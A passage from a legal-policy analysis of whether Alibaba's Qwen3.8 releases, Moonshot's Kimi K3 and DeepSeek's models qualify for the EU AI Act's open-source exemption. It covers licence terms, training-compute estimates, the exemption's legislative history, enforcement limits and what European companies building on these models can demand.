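Recital 103 is the main obstacle to this argument, because it excludes components that a provider offers against a price or otherwise monetises. Recitals aren't binding either, but the legislators wrote this one, not the Commission, so a court is less likely to set it aside. The recital also weakens the point that most users pay nothing, since charging only those who earn the most is a common way to make money from a free product. eWeek says Alibaba does this, using the Apache-licensed 27B model to attract developers and the Max licence to charge those who succeed.

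Under Recital 102, a "free and open-source" licence must let people freely use and redistribute the model, and a hosting company that needs Alibaba's permission can't freely do so. If a licence only had to be free of charge for most people, the 2024 agreement, with its limit of 100 million users, would also qualify, and the condition would exclude very little.

Alibaba would therefore probably lose, though the Court hasn't ruled on the question. Its chances would be somewhat better with Qwen3.8-Max, whose threshold exempts small hosting companies, than with Flash-Next. Until a court decides otherwise, Alibaba has to deal with the European Commission, which has already taken a position. The Commission's *General FAQ* requires a "truly free and open-source license".

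Alibaba's paid version of Qwen3.8-Max isn't what disqualifies the open one, since the Commission accepts paid premium versions alongside a free model. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable weights handle only text, while the hosted version adds image input, built-in tools and a default context of one million tokens. The exemption requires public parameters, and Alibaba hasn't published those for image input, so it would probably have to provide full documentation for the hosted version even if the text-only weights were under Apache 2.0.

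### Compute and the result for each release

Qwen3.8-Max may also have used too much training compute to qualify for the exemption. Training takes about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token (six operations for each of the 95 billion active parameters), so the model would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba hasn't published a token count, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

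Qwen3.8-Max is probably over the threshold. As a rough comparison, training it on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024 would have taken 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 84% of the threshold. Training it on the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would have taken 1.9 × 10^25, nearly twice the threshold. To stay below the threshold, Alibaba would have had to train its largest open model on little more than half as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Alibaba also trained the model with reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, some lasting several days, and that compute seems to count as well.

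Alibaba could notify the Commission and argue that Qwen3.8-Max doesn't match the most advanced models, but this would be harder for it than for DeepSeek. When Qwen3.8-Max came out, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth overall, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In Qwen's own tests, it scored 93.0 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.5 on PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate research papers, but 67.7 to Claude Fable 5's 80.0 on the programming test SWE-bench Pro. Alibaba's case improves as newer models overtake Qwen3.8-Max. Even if the Commission agreed, Alibaba would escape the systemic-risk duties but still owe the documentation, because the licence keeps the model outside the exemption.

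Flash-Next is far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, and 51 billion are in a separate lookup table that needs little computation. It would need about 278 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, or about 13 trillion if all 125 billion parameters were counted.

| Release | Licence | Who needs separate permission | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Exempt? |
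|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen License Agreement | Commercial products above 100 million monthly users | 23 trillion | No, because of the licence |
| Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Depends on the model | Probably, if below the threshold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | 62 trillion | Probably |
| Qwen3.8-Max (open weights) | Qwen3.8-Max License | Model hosts and AI work-assistant businesses above $50 million in 12 months | 17.5 trillion | Probably not, on licence and compute |
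| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Model hosts and AI work-assistant businesses of any size | 278 trillion | Probably not, because of the licence |

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so all 27 billion parameters count towards its training compute. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro was, that would have taken about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over half the threshold. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it a distilled descendant of Qwen3.8-Max. If so, the compute that Alibaba used to train Max doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, but the compute used to generate any private training text with Max does. Generating a token with Max takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP, so reaching the threshold would have required some 24 trillion generated tokens, which is hard to believe.

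The 27B model must also meet the condition on published information, and it may have the same weakness as DeepSeek's models. The model card for Qwen3.8-Max covers the architecture, settings, deployment tools and benchmark scores in detail, but has no section on limitations. A similar card for the 27B would omit information the Commission asks for. Whatever the licence, Alibaba must also have a copyright policy and publish a training-content summary for the 27B. It has said nothing about training data, which suggests that the summary may be missing.

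Qwen4-Max raises no question of exemption at all, because Alibaba has not released its weights.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive in much the same way. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one addition, the display duty, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That licence would probably pass the Commission's test. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, however, requires a company that runs a model-hosting business to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use once it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

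K3's licence is stricter than Qwen3.8-Max's on revenue but covers fewer businesses. It doesn't require companies that offer coding or office assistants to seek permission, and it expressly excludes end-user products that only use a model for particular features. Alibaba's Community License has no such exclusion in its definition of model hosting, so a company whose chatbot lets customers write their own prompts can be less sure whether the definition covers it. Moonshot also waives its conditions for people who use K3 through its own products or certified hosting partners. Despite these differences, K3 fails the Commission's test for the same reason as the two Qwen models.

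The revenue threshold targets cloud platforms that resell models. A writer on Interconnected, a technology blog, called it "comically low" because almost all such platforms already exceed it. K3 probably fails the compute condition too. Wallstreetcn reports that it has 103 billion active parameters, so it would reach the compute threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists another custom licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro", and 2.8 trillion parameters, the same total as K3. A custom licence can qualify, but this one may not if Moonshot kept the hosting clause. If K3.1 Pro also uses about as many active parameters as K3, it probably exceeds the compute threshold, in which case even an MIT licence wouldn't secure the exemption.

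## The dispute over the exemption and foreign models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, so it needed no exemption for open ones. Parliament and the member states added those rules in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. According to inno3, they designed the exemption for open models hastily, using concepts from software licences.

### The 2023 campaign

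Developers of open models lobbied throughout the negotiations. In 2023 Hugging Face published a joint policy paper with the code-hosting site GitHub, the licensing organisation Creative Commons, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, the think tank Open Future and others. ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?* reports that the group wanted clearer definitions of AI components and more freedom for research, and worried that the law would treat real-world testing as commercial activity. Separately, the image-model developer Stability AI objected in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that Parliament's draft exempted open-source components but left out models.

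According to Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), the coalition's joint paper proposed two tiers: documentation and transparency duties for every model, and heavier duties for the most advanced ones. The final deal adopted these tiers but added an exemption the coalition hadn't asked for, which freed openly licensed models from much of the documentation in the first tier. Open Future thought this was a mistake, since well-run open-source projects document their work anyway.

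In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a staff member who used to work for the EU takes responsibility for creating the exemption and says nobody at the time knew what open-source AI meant. That helps explain why so many of the conditions come from guidelines written two years later.

### The case for the exemption

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's site, describes the duties the exemption lifts as redundant or impractical for openly shared models. Neither argument fits large Chinese developers perfectly.

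Inspecting an open-weight model can reveal some of what developers must document, so the duties are partly redundant. In *Openness and AI*, a statement from the negotiations, Firefox maker Mozilla argued that permissive releases let researchers check a model's safety, and that companies building on a model can test it more easily when they have the weights. Regulators benefit too. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, reports that the EU has been testing Chinese open-weight models to assess their capabilities and limitations. But weights don't reveal where the training data came from, how much compute the developer used or what its own safety tests found.

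The claim that the duties are impractical applies much better to volunteers than to Alibaba. Mozilla didn't want obligations to exceed what open-source communities can manage, and gave EleutherAI and the BLOOM project as examples of work in the public interest. It also acknowledged that well-funded companies develop some of the most widely used open models. Castro argues in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that a company developing an open model on its own can comply as easily as one with a proprietary model, and sees no reason for the rules to favour or penalise open-source business models. The exemption has no size limit, however, so Alibaba can use it on the same terms as a research collective. The smallest projects rarely need it, because the Commission generally doesn't consider a model general-purpose unless its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

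Defenders also point to economic benefits. Mozilla quotes the coalition's argument that open-source development helps smaller companies compete, including in the EU. Osborne (2025), writing for the Linux Foundation's European branch in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, makes a similar case but stresses that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". With Chinese models, Europeans benefit mainly as users. The exemption also gives Chinese developers less reason to exclude the EU from their releases. If they did exclude it, any European company that built the model into a product would become responsible for the provider's duties. This last argument comes from the structure of the Act, not from the campaign.

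Mozilla wanted stricter conditions than the EU adopted. It asked for licences in line with the Open Source Initiative's definition and for a legal minimum of components that a provider must release, suggesting models, weights and training data. DeepSeek's MIT licence would have met the licence condition, but if the final list of components had included training data, neither DeepSeek's nor Alibaba's current models would qualify.

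### Open washing

Critics call it "open washing" when a developer describes a model as open but withholds much of what makes open-source software open. inno3 applies the term to licences with restrictive clauses, such as those for Meta's Llama models. The Commission's guidelines largely deal with that problem, as Qwen3.8-Max shows.

In the peer-reviewed legal analysis *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the Act encourages "openish" AI because it lacks a precise definition. This criticism mainly concerns Article 2(12), a separate exemption for AI systems. For models, the guidelines now provide much of the missing definition.

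The more serious complaint is that training data stay closed. Legislators anticipated this and still required providers of exempt models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. DeepSeek must therefore publish the same summary as the provider of a closed model. Its poor summary is a reason to enforce that duty, and perhaps to improve the template, which "falls short of expectations in many respects", according to Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025). Ending the exemption would mostly help the regulator, because providers give their technical documentation to authorities, not to rightsholders. Annex XI of the Act requires that documentation to include the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer selected them.

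Another proposal would put developers who keep their training data secret at a legal disadvantage, whatever licence they use. According to inno3, the European Parliament adopted a report in March 2026 recommending that the law presume a developer used a relevant protected work unless the developer is fully transparent about its training data. The developer could rebut the presumption. The report isn't law, but the French Senate passed a bill with a similar mechanism at first reading that April.

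Open Future's main objection is that the exemption gives developers who want to avoid paperwork a reason to choose an open licence while ignoring its spirit, because an open model can legally have less documentation than a closed one. Open Future would have limited the exemption to AI systems and applied the basic duties to all models.

The Chinese releases offer little evidence that this incentive matters much. DeepSeek adopted the MIT licence for R1 more than six months before the duties applied. In August 2026, just as the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Alibaba released two models under licences that probably forfeit the exemption. If avoiding documentation were a priority, Alibaba could have used Apache 2.0 for both. Apparently it either cared more about revenue from companies that host its models, or sees no benefit in the exemption because it doesn't expect the EU to enforce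 the documentation duties against it.

### Foreign developers without a representative

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that providers declare their own compliance, regulators can't verify it, and offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring EU rules. The article criticizes enforcement in general and appeared in April 2026, before the Commission could impose fines.

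A narrower objection follows from the text of Article 54, although it doesn't seem to have a prominent advocate. The exemption lets a Chinese developer offer a model throughout the EU without a representative there who is accountable for it. Normally the representative would also keep a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office for ten years. An exempt developer doesn't need that documentation either, so the Office has no file in Europe to consult if the developer stops cooperating.

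That could happen even if the developer is willing to help. In 2026 China barred its companies from answering the Commission's questions about JD.com's acquisition of the European retailer Ceconomy, calling the requests extraterritorial overreach. The Commission said it would keep asking, according to Ferrari (2026), in *EU to press ahead with FSR information requests outside the bloc*. The case falls under the EU's foreign subsidy rules. No similar ban is known for the AI Act, but if China imposed one, a file already in Europe would be valuable.

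There are good replies. The remaining duties and the fines apply to Chinese providers wherever they are based. These providers must also appoint a representative for any systemic-risk model, even one released under the MIT licence. Most importantly, a developer determined to ignore the Commission could also ignore the duty to appoint a representative, so the requirement would mainly bind developers who already intend to comply.

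Appointing a representative costs a company of Alibaba's size very little, but it would be much more of a burden for a volunteer project outside the EU. Removing this part of the exemption only for large companies would therefore do little harm, but it would help only with developers that cooperate at first and stop later.

### Who records the compute

The exemption is also partly circular. Annex XI requires technical documentation to state the computational resources used for training. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare this documentation, but whether it is exempt depends partly on those same resources. For example, V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is 97% of the threshold. If DeepSeek decides that the model is below the threshold, it can treat itself as exempt from recording the figure needed to prove it. This argument, too, follows from the text and has no obvious named proponent.

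The duty to notify the Commission also applies to open models, so their developers have to estimate the compute before the main training run. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concludes that companies must monitor their compute, check whether they meet the threshold and keep precise records in case regulators ask.

Yet a provider does not notify if its model is below the threshold, or if it believes so, and nobody checks its calculation unless the AI Office asks. Outsiders can use published figures to make a rough check on DeepSeek, but not on Qwen3.8-Max. Without figures, even informed observers can be wrong. For example, inno3 lists DeepSeek among about a dozen companies above the threshold, but names no model and gives no calculation.

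If a record is missing, the AI Office can demand the information, or the Commission can designate the model without it. Open weights make designation easier because the Office can test the model without the developer's help.

The Office's capacity is a bigger problem than its powers. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report, including their compute use. They were concerned that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

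Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because any compute threshold depends on someone reporting the compute. EU policymakers considered changing it after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. A simpler fix would be to require every provider that claims the exemption to publish an estimate of its training compute, which it needs anyway to know whether it must notify.

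### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, describes two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

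The Commission named no recipients, and it is not publicly known whether any Chinese company received a request. A spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), but Asia could mean Japan or South Korea. Alibaba would be an obvious candidate under Virkkunen's criteria, because it doesn't appear to have published a summary for any Qwen model. DeepSeek has published an account of V4's data, but it falls well short of the template.

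The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A company that doesn't reply can receive a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. A developer that relies on the exemption should therefore be ready to explain why it hasn't prepared the documentation or appointed a representative.

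Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about recent safety incidents. No comparable action against a Chinese developer is publicly known, so Cerqueira Da Costa's claim about offshore developers remains untested.

Chinese commentators treat the Act as a law that companies need to follow. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the rules cover providers outside the EU and that the AI Office can have models taken off the market. The same month, Shanghai's service platform for companies expanding abroad carried a compliance report from East China University of Political Science and Law on which Chinese models come under the Act, what authorised representatives must do and how the model rules could affect companies' plans for foreign markets. DeepSeek's V4 documentation, which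 uses phrases from the guidelines, also suggests that some developers are paying attention. This doesn't prove that they would answer a request if Beijing objected.

### What European companies can demand

A European company that builds on DeepSeek or Qwen has duties whether or not the model is exempt. Since August 2026, companies that offer chatbots have had to make sure people are told that they are talking to an AI. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many uses in education and employment, will apply from December 2027. Mozilla had supported duties for model developers partly so that smaller companies downstream wouldn't have to do all the checking themselves, but companies that use an exempt model have to do much of it.

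Suppose a company uses Qwen3.8-27B, which is probably exempt, in a tool that marks school exams. Alibaba must publish the basic information on how to use the model, but doesn't have to answer the company's questions. The company can test the weights for accuracy and bias on real exam papers, and may learn more from this than from Alibaba's general benchmark scores. But it can't find out from its own tests whether the exam questions were in the training data, or what problems Alibaba found before release.

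If the company used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead, it would probably have a right to documentation, because the Qwen Community License disqualifies that model from the exemption. Alibaba might still refuse, or argue that its licence qualifies. The company could report Alibaba through the AI Office's channel for downstream providers, but a complaint could take far longer to resolve than a product launch allows. Until the Office has forced a Chinese developer to provide documentation, a company would be wise to expect only the public information, whichever model it chooses.

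Article 25(4) may give providers of high-risk systems another right. It requires suppliers of components to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Osborne notes that the exemption for openly licensed components doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the article might require DeepSeek to sign an agreement with every European company that uses V4-Flash in a high-risk system, even though Article 53(2) lifts its ordinary documentation duty. But it isn't clear that publishing weights counts as supplying a component, and DeepSeek doesn't know who has downloaded them, so a company can't count on getting such an agreement.

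Missing information can also make a European company a provider. Normally this happens only if the company retrains a model using more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't determine the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP, according to the guide on Hugging Face's site. The company's duties as a provider then cover only its own changes, which it must document unless it qualifies for the exemption itself.

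Alibaba hasn't published how many tokens it trained Qwen3.8-27B on, so the lower limit applies, which allows retraining on about 206 billion tokens. A company that adapts the model thoroughly to a European language could exceed that. If Alibaba disclosed that it had trained the model on, say, 33 trillion tokens, the limit would rise to 11 trillion, more than 50 times as many.
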